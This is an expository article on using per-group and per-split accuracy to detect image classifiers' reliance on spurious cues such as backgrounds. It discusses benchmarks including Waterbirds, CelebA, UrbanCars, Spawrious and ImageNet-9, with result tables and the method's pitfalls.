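# Per-split accuracy as a test for spurious correlations in vision benchmarks

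## Why average accuracy hides a spurious correlation

Per-split accuracy is a test for image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "waterbird" to a picture. Researchers usually judge a classifier by its average accuracy, the share of images it labels correctly in a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of labelled images. But a classifier can reach a high average by responding to something that often accompanies the right label, such as the scenery behind the animal. To detect this, an evaluator separately scores the images where the scenery suits the label and those where it does not. A much lower score on the second group suggests that the classifier depends on the scenery. It does not prove this, because those images may be harder for other reasons, and ruling those reasons out is the main difficulty of the method.

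### Cues, labels and groups

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto photographs of scenery, which has become the usual example. Each picture is labelled waterbird (gulls, pelicans, mallards and the like) or landbird, and its background is either water or land. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so a classifier could do well on them by using only the background. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (Ghosal, Ming and Li, 2022) separates features that are essential to the label, such as webbed feet or feather colour, from those that only accompany it, such as a stretch of water, which can change without changing the label.

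An association of this kind is a *spurious correlation*. It links a cue to a label in the training data, but the cue does not define the label, and the link can fail in other data. The cue, here the background, is the *spurious attribute*.

Statisticians use "spurious" more narrowly, for a correlation that is not causal and arises by chance or through a third variable. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed the machine-learning literature and found very few papers that relied on a causal definition. Researchers more often objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, because it did not carry over to new data, because a person would not have used it, or because it did harm. A correlation that is spurious in the statistical sense can still help prediction. Tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the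 phase of the moon, and neither causes the other, yet a model that predicted tides from brightness might do reasonably well. Water behind a bird is informative in much the same way. An evaluator who calls it spurious has already judged, before measuring anything, what the label "waterbird" ought to depend on.

The judgement is easier in medicine. Bell and Wang describe a network that Zech and colleagues trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. The network learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient and that appears in the corner of the image. Technicians at different hospitals place the token in slightly different positions, so its position helped the network predict how common pneumonia was at each hospital, and nobody would want a diagnosis to depend on that.

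A *group* is all the images that share one label and one value of each spurious attribute. Two labels and two backgrounds give four groups: waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on land and landbirds on water. In a *majority group*, the attribute agrees with the usual association, and in a *minority group* it does not. The names fit because the largest groups are those where the correlation holds, as *ViG-Bias* (2024) states in its formal set-up. Of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds, only 56 show a waterbird on land. The terms apply to combinations of label and attribute, not to either alone. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces that Sagawa and colleagues also used, the label is hair colour, the spurious attribute is gender, and the smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images.

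Each additional attribute multiplies the number of groups. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tests models on UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures in which the background and an added object, such as a traffic light or a cow, usually both match the type of car. Two car types, two backgrounds and two kinds of object make eight groups. The distinction between majority and minority groups is then slightly less clear, because a city car on a city street beside a cow has the usual background but not the usual object.

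### Two meanings of "split"

"Split" has two meanings in this field, and papers often switch between them without notice. In the older sense, a split is one of the sets into which researchers divide a dataset before they begin: a training set for teaching the model, a validation set for choosing settings such as the length of training, and a test set reserved for the final score. *Partition* is a clearer name for these.

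In the other use, a *split* is a subset of the evaluation images defined by how the spurious attribute relates to the label. *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized* (2022) gives the simplest version. The label and attribute each take the value +1 or −1, and the data are divided into two parts, rather than four groups, by whether the values are equal. In the bird example, one split contains waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, and the other contains waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

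Every partition can contain images from both splits, and the measured gap between splits depends heavily on which partition the evaluator scores. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard ResNet50 on Waterbirds until it labelled every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. Comparing splits within the training partition would therefore have shown no gap, but accuracy in the worst group was 60.0% on the test images. A large network can fit a few dozen exceptions without learning anything that helps it label new ones.

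### What the average conceals

Suppose that in a test set of 4,000 bird pictures, 95% show waterbirds on water or landbirds on land. A model that uses only the background, labeling every bird on water a waterbird and every bird on land a landbird, would get those 95% right and the other 5% wrong. A model that uses only the bird, and is right 95% of the time on any background, would have the same average accuracy.

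| Group | Images | Correct: background-only model | Correct: bird-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water (majority) | 1,900 | 1,900 | 1,805 |
| Landbirds on land (majority) | 1,900 | 1,900 | 1,805 |
| Waterbirds on land (minority) | 100 | 0 | 95 |
| Landbirds on water (minority) | 100 | 0 | 95 |
| All | 4,000 | 3,800 (95%) | 3,800 (95%) |

The averages are identical. Yet the background-only model scores 100% on the majority groups and 0% on the minority groups, while the bird-only model scores 95% on all four. The reason is plain once the average is written as a weighted sum:

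average accuracy = 0.95 × (accuracy where the cue agrees) + 0.05 × (accuracy where it does not).

Average accuracy weights each group by its share of the test set. If minority images make up 5% of the test set, a model can lose 20 points of accuracy on them and its average will fall by only one point. If the test set had equal numbers of images from the four groups, the background-only model would drop to 50%, while the bird-only model would stay at 95%.

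Real models fall between these two. The ResNet50 that scored 60.0% on its worst group had an average accuracy of 97.3%, with each group weighted by its share of the training images. A pure background classifier would have scored zero on that group, so the network had evidently learned something about birds too. Average accuracy doesn't show how much a model depends on a cue such as the background.

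A good average on a general benchmark also does little to predict how a model will perform where cues mislead. Sarridis and colleagues evaluated 194 publicly available models on ImageNet and measured each model's worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Three of the models scored 85.0%, 83.1% and 83.0% on ImageNet, but their worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars were 73.6%, 86.4% and 31.2%, respectively. The two benchmarks set different tasks, so some of that spread may reflect how well each model distinguishes sedans from pickups, apart from any effect of the scenery. Still, someone choosing among the three by ImageNet score could not have foreseen it. Across all 194 models, the rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and worst-group accuracy was 0.68 on CelebA, which has one spurious attribute, and 0.27 on UrbanCars, which has two.

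### How models come to depend on a cue

The ordinary way to train a classifier is *empirical risk minimization*, or ERM. It looks for the settings θ of the model that make the average error on the training images as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its label, and the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the model's prediction gets worse. The formula does not include the spurious attribute. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) conclude that training will favour the attribute if it correlates strongly with the label and is easier to learn. As with the test average, the training average mostly reflects the majority of images. Once the model has learned to use the background, it classifies 95% of the images correctly, and the rest have little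 weight in the sum.

A strong correlation in the data is not enough to make a model rely on a spurious attribute. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, name two further conditions: how easily the model can learn the attribute and how easily it can learn the true label. In their example, the colour of a digit correlates with its value, but a model that receives the images in greyscale cannot use the colour, however strong the correlation. An evaluator therefore has to test the model rather than only count how often birds and backgrounds coincide.

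Many of the tests concern models that had no training on the task in question. In *zero-shot classification* the model labels an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes. The best-known model of this type is CLIP, short for Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training, which the company OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. OpenAI's *CLIP*, the company's introduction to the model, describes the exercise: given an image, CLIP had to pick out the text that really belonged to it from 32,768 randomly sampled snippets. The model has two parts, an image encoder $\phi_I$ and a text encoder $\phi_T$, and each turns its input into a list of numbers in a common space. To sort birds, a user writes one sentence per class, such as "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird", and the prediction is the class whose sentence $t_c$ lies closest to the image $x$:

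$$f(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ \mathrm{sim}(\phi_I(x), \phi_T(t_c))$$

The similarity measure, sim, is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers.

OpenAI argued that benchmark scores are more trustworthy for a model that has not been trained on the benchmark, because the model cannot have learned patterns specific to it. OpenAI's researchers found some evidence for this when they fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training images. Accuracy on the ImageNet test set rose by almost 10%, but average accuracy on seven other datasets did not improve, so much of the gain was specific to ImageNet.

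The argument, though, covers only shortcuts that a model learned from the benchmark, not ones it learned earlier. Sarridis and colleagues point out that models like CLIP learn from loosely curated web data in which the same things often appear together, and that zero-shot use includes no later training that might correct this. Photos of ducks, for example, tend to show them on ponds. For a zero-shot model, the "training data" in the definition of a spurious correlation are these image-text pairs, which outsiders often cannot inspect. OpenAI's 400 million pairs are proprietary. An evaluator who calls waterbirds on land a minority group for CLIP is assuming that the web data has the same imbalance as the benchmark.

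The wording of the class descriptions can also introduce the spurious cue. The UrbanCars class names, "urban" and "country", describe the backgrounds as well as the cars, so Sarridis and colleagues used words such as "sedan" and "jeep" instead.

### From a gap to a cue

A model with a good score may still be what *ShortcutProbe* (2025) calls "right for the wrong reasons". Measuring accuracy on each split can help detect this. Sagawa and colleagues state that a model that has learned the correlation between attribute and label should do poorly on the groups where that correlation fails. When an evaluator sees poor accuracy on those groups, they infer that the model relies on the attribute.

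Inferring from an accuracy gap that a model relies on a cue requires splits that differ only in that cue. Ghosal and colleagues came close to this in one experiment, where they cut out each bird and placed it on both a water and a land background, so that both pictures showed the same bird. Ordinary photographs can differ in other ways. A duck on land may be half hidden in grass, and a model that ignored backgrounds would still do worse on it. Conversely, if the pictures of ducks on water happen to be blurrier, a model that does rely on water may show hardly any gap.

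Bell and colleagues built a benchmark of animals and plants from Asia and Europe, with the continent as the attribute. They chose the continent because it is hard to infer from the picture, and a simple classifier on features from a pretrained network predicted it no better than chance. The accuracy of a model trained in the ordinary way still varied across the groups, with a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, compared with 12.7 on Waterbirds. The continent can hardly explain that variation; perhaps one class was easier than the other.

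The inference also needs enough images in each split. If the test partition has only 20 waterbirds on land, each image changes the accuracy on that split by five percentage points, and a few unusual images can create or hide a gap. Sagawa and colleagues divided each class of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in their validation and test partitions so that the rare combinations would have enough images to measure. They could do this because they made the images themselves, whereas with CelebA they were limited to the blond men in the dataset.

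Even when both assumptions hold, the result applies only to the cue the evaluator chose. A model that is equally accurate across backgrounds may still depend on a perch or a photographer's watermark that nobody has annotated.

An evaluator first chooses the splits, which can come from images already labeled for the cue, edited copies of the same image, or ordinary photographs. The evaluator then measures accuracy on each split and estimates how much chance could have changed the scores. If a gap remains after allowing for chance, the evaluator tests whether the cue causes it. Comparing models comes last, because two models can show the same gap for different reasons.

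## Splits made by crossing each class with a labelled cue

The most common way to choose the splits is to label every image for both its class and the cue, and to treat each combination as a group. With $|Y|$ classes and $|A|$ values of the cue, there are $|A| \times |Y|$ groups. Two splits, one where the cue agrees with the class label and one where it does not, would be enough to reveal a gap, but the full set of groups also lets an evaluator compare accuracy within one class. For example, if accuracy differs between waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water, the reason cannot be that waterbirds are harder to recognize than landbirds. The gap can still come from other differences between the two sets of images, and how far a dataset rules those out depends on how its makers obtained the images.

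### Waterbirds and CelebA

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of bird photographs labelled with each bird's species and outline. They counted seabirds (such as albatrosses and puffins) and waterfowl (such as grebes) as waterbirds, and every other species as a landbird. They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a picture from Places, a collection of scenes. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests.

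Pasting birds onto backgrounds removes the need to annotate the attribute, since whoever pastes the bird knows the background. If birds are assigned to backgrounds at random, the birds on land should also be no blurrier or more awkwardly posed than the birds on water. The method also makes it easy to change the cue. Bell and colleagues built Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural scenes in place of water and land. Ordinary training again produced unequal accuracy across the groups, with a standard deviation of 15.6 points against 12.7 on Waterbirds, so the gap evidently does not depend on anything specific to water.

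Pasting birds onto new backgrounds makes the images less realistic. A gull with a cut-out edge in front of bamboo does not look like a photograph of a gull in a field, and a model may treat the two differently. The backgrounds may also differ in difficulty, because a dark bird may stand out against a lake and disappear against a forest. Testing both classes on both backgrounds helps a little to distinguish this effect from reliance on the background. If forests only made birds harder to see, accuracy on landbirds should also be lower on land, whereas a model that relies on the background should do better with landbirds there.

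CelebA needed no pasting, because its photographs already carry labels for many attributes, including "blond hair" and "male". Sagawa and colleagues call the second class "dark", though it contains everyone whose hair is not labelled blond. The released datasets have the following group sizes:

| Dataset | Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
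| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | All | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |
| CelebA | Dark-haired women | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Dark-haired men | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blond women | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Blond men | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |
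| CelebA | All | 162,770 | 19,867 | 19,962 |

Waterbirds uses CUB's official test partition, and Sagawa and colleagues set aside a random 20% of the remaining images for validation. They divided each class in the test partition evenly between land and water backgrounds. Under the 95% rule, only about 64 of the 1,284 test waterbirds would have been on land, and each bird would have changed that group's accuracy by more than one and a half percentage points. The test partition still has about three and a half landbirds for every waterbird.

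Balancing the test partition changes what "average accuracy" measures. Half of the 5,794 test images show a bird on the wrong background, so a plain average gives those images half the weight. Sagawa and colleagues instead weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training data. Anyone comparing average accuracies on Waterbirds from two papers needs to know which average each paper used.

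The balanced validation partition is the more questionable choice, because researchers use it to select settings such as training length. In practice, they would probably draw validation images at random from the same skewed data as the training images, which here would have left about 13 waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge this, but they wanted to compare training methods under stable settings and expected a skewed validation partition to make tuning harder and noisier.

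The CelebA splits follow the dataset's official partitions, so blond men are about as rare in the test images as in the training images. The terms "majority group" and "minority group" fit CelebA badly. Blond hair is associated with women, so dark-haired women go against the association, yet they are the largest group, with 44% of the training images. The association is strong only among blond people, 94% of whom are women, while dark-haired people are split almost evenly between men and women.

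Only 24% of the women and 2% of the men in CelebA are blond, so a model that knew only a person's gender would do best to guess "dark" for everyone. That guess is right for 85% of the training images and wrong for every blond person. Unlike the background-only model on Waterbirds, such a model could not tell the two classes apart. Gender helps only in combination with the hair. When the hair is hard to make out, a model can gain accuracy by guessing "blond" more readily for a woman than for a man. A gap on CelebA thus reflects how a model settles doubtful cases, while a gap on Waterbirds may reflect a cue that could replace the bird altogether.

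The gender label is open to objection because it has only two values and records how someone looked in a photograph, which may not be how they would describe themselves. Experimenters also cannot swap gender as they would swap a lake for a forest, because it is not an object in the picture. Celebrity photographs of men and women tend to differ in hair length, make-up and dress, and a model could respond to any of these. A gap between blond women and blond men shows that accuracy varies with the label, but it does not show which visible feature is responsible.

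Errors in the attribute labels affect the smallest group most. If 1% of the 2,480 blond women in the test partition were mislabelled "male", about 25 of them would join the 180 blond men and make up about an eighth of that group, and the measured gap would shrink. Bell and colleagues found a related effect in Waterbirds. As they corrupted more of the background labels, their statistic for how much of a task's difficulty comes from the cue became less reliable.

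### What ordinary training did to the groups

Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet50 that had already learned from other images and trained it further on each dataset. They tried three regimes of ordinary training (ERM). In one they used standard settings and continued until the network fitted the training images. In another they added a strong penalty on large weights, which keeps a network from fitting every image. In the last they stopped after a single pass through the data. The percentages of correct answers were:

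| Training regime | Partition | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Training | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Standard | Test | 97.3 | 60.0 | 94.8 | 41.1 |
| Strong penalty | Training | 97.6 | 35.7 | 95.7 | 40.4 |
| Strong penalty | Test | 95.7 | 21.3 | 95.8 | 37.8 |
| One pass | Training | 86.2 | 7.1 | 91.3 | 14.2 |
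| One pass | Test | 93.8 | 6.7 | 94.6 | 25.0 |

The paper's best-known result comes from the standard regime. The network mislabels more than half of the blond men in CelebA, an even worse failure than the one on Waterbirds.

The other two regimes show why the training partition can't be used for the diagnosis. The gap appears in both partitions when something prevents the network from memorizing, but only on the test images when the network can memorize. Accuracy on the training groups therefore depends mainly on whether the network had the capacity and time to memorize individual exceptions.

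After one pass the network behaved almost like the background-only model of the earlier example. It had already learned something about the rarer class and was not just calling nearly every bird a landbird. Waterbirds make up 23% of the weighted total, so a network that missed all of them could score at most 77%, and this one scored 93.8%. If waterbirds on land are the worst group, the network recognized only 6.7% of them but must have recognized more than three quarters of the waterbirds on water.

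Sagawa and colleagues studied a remedy called group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the loss of the group with the highest loss instead of the average loss. Combined with the strong penalty, it reached a worst-group test accuracy of 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA, compared with 21.3% and 37.8% for ordinary training under the same penalty. Average accuracy stayed above 93%. Under standard settings, group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was only 41.1%, because a network that already fits every training image has no training group with a high loss to reduce.

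Group DRO requires an attribute label for every training image, which takes much more labelling than the test images alone. Sagawa and colleagues tested how exact those labels must be by replacing the gender label with one for wearing lipstick and adding four attributes irrelevant to the problem (eyeglasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face). Five attributes and one class label, each with two values, make 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the gender label and 37.8% with ordinary training. An approximate label can evidently provide much of the benefit. The result also supports the worry about what the gender label stands for, since a lipstick label identifies much the same difficulty.

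### UrbanCars and two cues at once

Most photographs contain more than one cue. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built UrbanCars to study what happens when two cues, the background and an added object, accompany the label. They pasted a car in the middle of each scene and the object to its right. Urban cars are sedans and hatchbacks, and country cars are trucks and vans. Urban backgrounds are alleys and crosswalks, and country backgrounds are forest roads and field roads. The urban objects include fireplugs and stop signs, and the country objects are farm animals.

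Each cue matches the car in 95% of the training images, independently of the other. Both therefore match in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of cases, and neither matches in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. Each type of car has 4,000 training images, so the two types are equally common, unlike the birds. The validation and test images have no such correlations. The accuracies in the last column follow by arithmetic from the scores that Li and colleagues report for a ResNet50 after ordinary training, with the two types of car taken together:

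| Background | Added object | Share of training images | Training images per car type | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Usual | 90.25% | 3,610 | about 99% |
| Unusual | Usual | 4.75% | 190 | 82.3% |
| Usual | Unusual | 4.75% | 190 | 86.4% |
| Unusual | Unusual | 0.25% | 10 | 28.4% |

Li and colleagues summarize such results in three gaps, one for the background, one for the object and one for both. Each gap is the drop from *in-distribution accuracy*, the average across splits weighted by their shares of the training data. In-distribution accuracy was 97.6% here, and the drops were 15.3, 11.2 and 69.2 points. Accuracy on images where both cues match is about a point and a half higher, so gaps measured from it would be larger by that amount.

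When both cues mislead, the network does worse than chance. Difficulty alone would lower accuracy only towards 50%, so the network must be following the cues against the evidence of the car. The joint drop is also far larger than the two single drops added together, but this does not require the cues to reinforce each other in some special way. Suppose the network adds up evidence from the car, the background and the object, the total varies from image to image along a bell curve, and each misleading cue subtracts a fixed amount. The three higher accuracies then predict about 35% for the group with two misleading cues, not far above the 28.4% observed. Under these assumptions, one misleading cue removes most of the margin in favour of the correct answer, and the second usually makes the total favour the wrong one.

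The size of a gap depends a good deal on whether the other cue is held fixed. An evaluator who had labelled only the backgrounds would average over both kinds of object. For the same network, the background gap would be about 37 points in a balanced test partition, about 19 if the objects kept their training proportions, and about 17 if every picture had a usual object. A split by background alone therefore measures reliance on the background together with the effect of the unlabelled object.

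Worst-group accuracy has a related weakness with several cues, as Li and colleagues point out, because it reflects only the groups where both cues are unusual. Their tests of group DRO show what it can miss. They gave the method labels for both cues, for the background alone or for the object alone, and measured the drops from in-distribution accuracy in points:

| Labels supplied | In-distribution accuracy | Drop, unusual background | Drop, unusual object | Drop, both unusual |
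|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Both cues | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Background only | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Object only | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |

With background labels alone, the background gap shrank by almost three quarters, but the object gap more than doubled. Accuracy on images with two unusual cues still rose, from 28.4% to 39.5%. An evaluator who looked only at that figure, or only at the background gap, would have reported an improvement and missed that the network relied more on objects such as the cow or the fireplug. The paper's title compares this pattern to the arcade game in which hitting one mole brings up another.

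A network's reliance on each cue can also change during training. Li and colleagues measured how often the network's answers matched the background label and how often they matched the object label. After the first pass through the training data, 82.6% of answers matched the background and 60.6% matched the object. After the second, both figures were a little above 70%. Two evaluators who stopped training one pass apart could therefore disagree about which cue matters more.

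With two cues, the rarest combination in UrbanCars has only ten training images of each type of car. A third cue of the same strength would make sixteen groups, and the rarest would be expected to hold half an image per type of car. UrbanCars is artificial because pasting together new pictures can fill the rare groups in the test partition. Its eight groups have also been useful for evaluating models that never trained on it, including the 194 that Sarridis and colleagues compared in 2026. For cues in existing photographs, Li and colleagues created ImageNet-W, which adds a watermark to ordinary test images.

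### Spawrious and correlations between sets of classes

The bird, face and car benchmarks each have two classes, so a model can misclassify an image in only one way, and its errors carry little information. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) uses four dog breeds and six backgrounds: beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow. Lynch and colleagues generated about 152,000 images with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, using prompts that varied the breed, background, fur, pose and time of day. They then captioned each image with a second model and discarded those whose captions lacked key words such as "dog".

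In the *one-to-one* versions of Spawrious, each breed has its own background. In the hard version, bulldogs appear in the jungle, dachshunds on mountains, labradors in snow and corgis in the desert. This pairing holds for 97% of the pictures in one part of the training data and 87% in another, and the remaining dogs of every breed are on a beach. A training method can use the difference between the two parts to detect that the link is unstable. In the test set, each breed appears on a background that belonged to another breed in training, so dachshunds, for example, appear in snow. The model is therefore tested on pairings it has never seen, which is more demanding than Waterbirds, where the training data includes a few examples of every combination.

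The *many-to-many* versions link a pair of breeds to a pair of backgrounds. In the hard version, bulldogs and dachshunds share the beach and the snow in training, while labradors and corgis share the mountains and the desert. The background therefore narrows the choice to two breeds but does not determine which one is correct. The test set swaps the pairs of backgrounds. A model that used the background to pick the pair and the dog to pick the breed within it would classify every training picture correctly and every test picture wrongly, even though it had learned to tell the breeds in each pair apart.

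After ordinary training, a ResNet50 scored 77.5%, 76.6% and 71.3% on the easy, medium and hard one-to-one tests, and 83.8%, 53.1% and 58.7% on the many-to-many tests. Lynch and colleagues report that all the methods they tried scored 98% to 99% when the test pictures kept the training backgrounds. With this network, the best of six methods, including group DRO, reached 68.9% on the hard many-to-many test.

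The difficulty levels don't always match the scores, since the ordinary network did worse on the medium many-to-many test than on the hard one. Lynch and colleagues chose the levels by trying combinations of breeds and backgrounds and testing an ordinarily trained classifier on them. They don't explain why some combinations are harder than others. A lower score on the hard version may therefore reflect either greater reliance on the cue or scenes in which those breeds are harder to tell apart.

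The errors are better evidence of reliance on the cue than the scores are. In the hard one-to-one test, the most common mistake was to classify dachshunds in snow as labradors, the breed shown in snow in the training data. If snow only made dogs harder to see, there would be no particular reason for the network to choose that breed. Some breeds look alike, so an evaluator would still want to know how often the network confuses the same two breeds on other backgrounds. Even so, the direction of the errors ties the accuracy gap to the cue more closely than any two-class design can.

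Generated pictures avoid cut-out edges and are easy to make in any combination. But the dog in the snow is a different dog from the one on the mountain, and the generator may draw some breeds less faithfully in places where they rarely appear in its training data. The caption filter is a weak check on this, because a caption can mention a dog even if the dog isn't a corgi. High accuracy on the usual backgrounds suggests that the labels there are mostly right, but labels for the unusual combinations may be less accurate.

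### Photographs labelled by context

MetaShift and NICO++ cross each class with labelled contexts in ordinary photographs. Bell and colleagues use a version of MetaShift with cat and dog as the classes and indoors or outdoors as the attribute. NICO++ has many more classes of animals and objects, in contexts such as grass, water or dim light. Because nothing in the pictures is artificial, a model's behaviour on them is a better guide to its behaviour in use. However, the photographs are controlled only for the grouping, so the groups can differ in other ways. For example, an outdoor cat is likely to be smaller in the frame than a cat on a sofa.

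Another difficulty is that the correlation may be weak or absent. Lynch and colleagues object that MetaShift and NICO, the predecessor of NICO++, group photographs by context without explicitly linking context to label. If cats are about as common outdoors as indoors, the context doesn't help predict the label, and a gap in accuracy between the groups must have another cause. Users of such a dataset have to create the imbalance when they select the training images, or at least measure how strong it is.

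Bell and colleagues ran many training methods on all four benchmarks, and their 2024 results are a fair guide to what such methods achieve. The best worst-group accuracies were 87.0% on Waterbirds, 87.8% on CelebA, 80.0% on MetaShift and 37.8% on NICO++. Sagawa and colleagues had already reported 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA for group DRO. The newer figures are lower because Bell and colleagues used a common procedure for all methods, while the earlier ones came from a wider search over settings. On MetaShift, the accuracy of an ordinarily trained model varied across groups with a standard deviation of 9.8 points, not far above the 6.5 points on the animals and plants of Asia and Europe, where the model had no usable cue. The very low score on NICO++ is weak evidence of reliance on context, because with so many combinations of class and context, the worst group may consist of a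 few difficult photographs of a class that the model classifies poorly in every context.

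## Splits made by editing the cue in matched images

Even in Waterbirds, the birds on land are different birds from those on water, and only random assignment makes the two sets comparable. An evaluator can go further and show the same object with both cues, as Ghosal and colleagues did in one experiment, so that harder objects cannot cause a gap. Write $x_i^{+}$ for the version of picture $i$ in which the cue agrees with the label and $x_i^{-}$ for the version in which it does not, and let $c$ be 1 if the model labels a version correctly and 0 otherwise. The split gap is the average difference within the $n$ pairs:

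$$\text{split gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(c(x_i^{+}) - c(x_i^{-})\right)$$

An object that the model never recognizes doesn't affect the gap between the two scores, because it lowers both equally. Pairs where the model is right only on the misleading version cancel pairs where it is right only on the other version, so the share of answers that change can be larger than the gap. For UrbanCars, *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports both group gaps and the share of answers that change when only the background changes. That share was 22.9% for a ResNet50 after ordinary training.

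The drawback is that somebody has to edit the pictures, and editing can change more than the cue.

### ImageNet-9 and its background gap

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) introduced ImageNet-9, the best-known benchmark of this kind, in *Noise or Signal*. They built it from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They grouped 370 of those classes into nine broad ones (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish) and kept photographs in which annotators had drawn exactly one box around an object. The test set has 450 images for each of the nine classes.

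To cut out an object, they used GrabCut, an algorithm that separates an object's pixels from its surroundings. To obtain a background without the object, they removed the whole box and filled the hole with copies of a strip of scenery from beside it. They deliberately avoided neural networks that invent the missing part of a picture, because such a network might have learned to fill a hole in a flower with an insect. They also checked the test images by hand, discarding cut-outs that missed the object or kept much of the old background. The pieces combine as follows:

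| Variant | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Mixed-Same | Cut-out | From another image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Cut-out | From an image of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Cut-out | From the next class in a fixed order |
| Only-FG | Cut-out | Black |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | Rectangle filled with scenery | Unchanged |

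The *background gap* is accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. The baseline is Mixed-Same rather than the original photographs because the originals differ from Mixed-Rand in more than the background's class. Mixed images may have rough edges and faint traces of the old scenery around the object. Both Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand can have these flaws, so subtracting one score from the other should largely remove their effect.

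These results from 2020 show that the choice of baseline matters a great deal. The last column gives the drop that an evaluator would have reported by using the original photographs as the baseline.

| Model | Trained on | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap | Drop from Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 (small) | ImageNet | 91.0% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 | 34.9 |
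| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 | 19.9 |
| ResNet50 | The nine classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 | 20.7 |

The two ResNet50s look almost equally dependent on the background when the drop in accuracy is measured from the original photographs, but one has more than twice the gap of the other when the drop is measured from Mixed-Same. For the network with the smaller gap, most of the drop from the original photographs comes from being shown a cut-out at all. Across all the architectures Xiao and colleagues tested, the gap was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes. They examined whether ImageNet's finer classes or larger number of images explained the difference. Finer classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and more images had no noticeable effect, so they left the question open.

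Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand also use the same nine kinds of scenery, so neither should have harder backgrounds overall. An experiment with retrained networks supports this. A network trained on original photographs scored 73.8% on Mixed-Same and 53.6% on Mixed-Rand. A network trained on Mixed-Rand images, where the background carries no information about the label, scored 71.3% and 71.5%. If the Mixed-Rand test images were inherently harder, the second network should also have scored lower on them, although it had been trained on similarly odd combinations of object and background. Because it relied less on scenery, it was less accurate on original photographs, scoring 73.2% against the first network's 86.0%.

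The background gap probably understates the effect of a wrong background. Because Mixed-Rand backgrounds are drawn at random from nine classes, about one in nine should still come from the object's own class. On Mixed-Next, where every background comes from another class, the ResNet50 trained on the nine classes scored 71.2%, which would make its gap 18.7 points instead of 14.3. The broad classes also narrow the gap, since an ostrich on a duck's pond counts as a matching pair.

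Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most harmful background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, they found one that made the network predict the background's class. That figure measures the worst case, so it is not directly comparable to the average gap.

Researchers still use ImageNet-9. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) applies it to 24 ready-made classifiers by adding up the probabilities that each assigns to the ImageNet classes within a broad class. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares three ways of pretraining a model on images and text, with the same architecture and data, and trains a simple classifier on the features of each. Subtracting from Mixed-Same accuracy gives background gaps of 12.1 points for InfoNCE, 11.1 for SigLIP and 11.3 for LeVLJEPA, the method that the paper proposes. The difference between SigLIP and LeVLJEPA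 is about eight of 4,050 test images. The paper instead measures the drop from accuracy on the original photographs, which is smallest for LeVLJEPA, at 17.2 points against 18.1 for SigLIP. Neither ordering is strong evidence of which method depends less on backgrounds.

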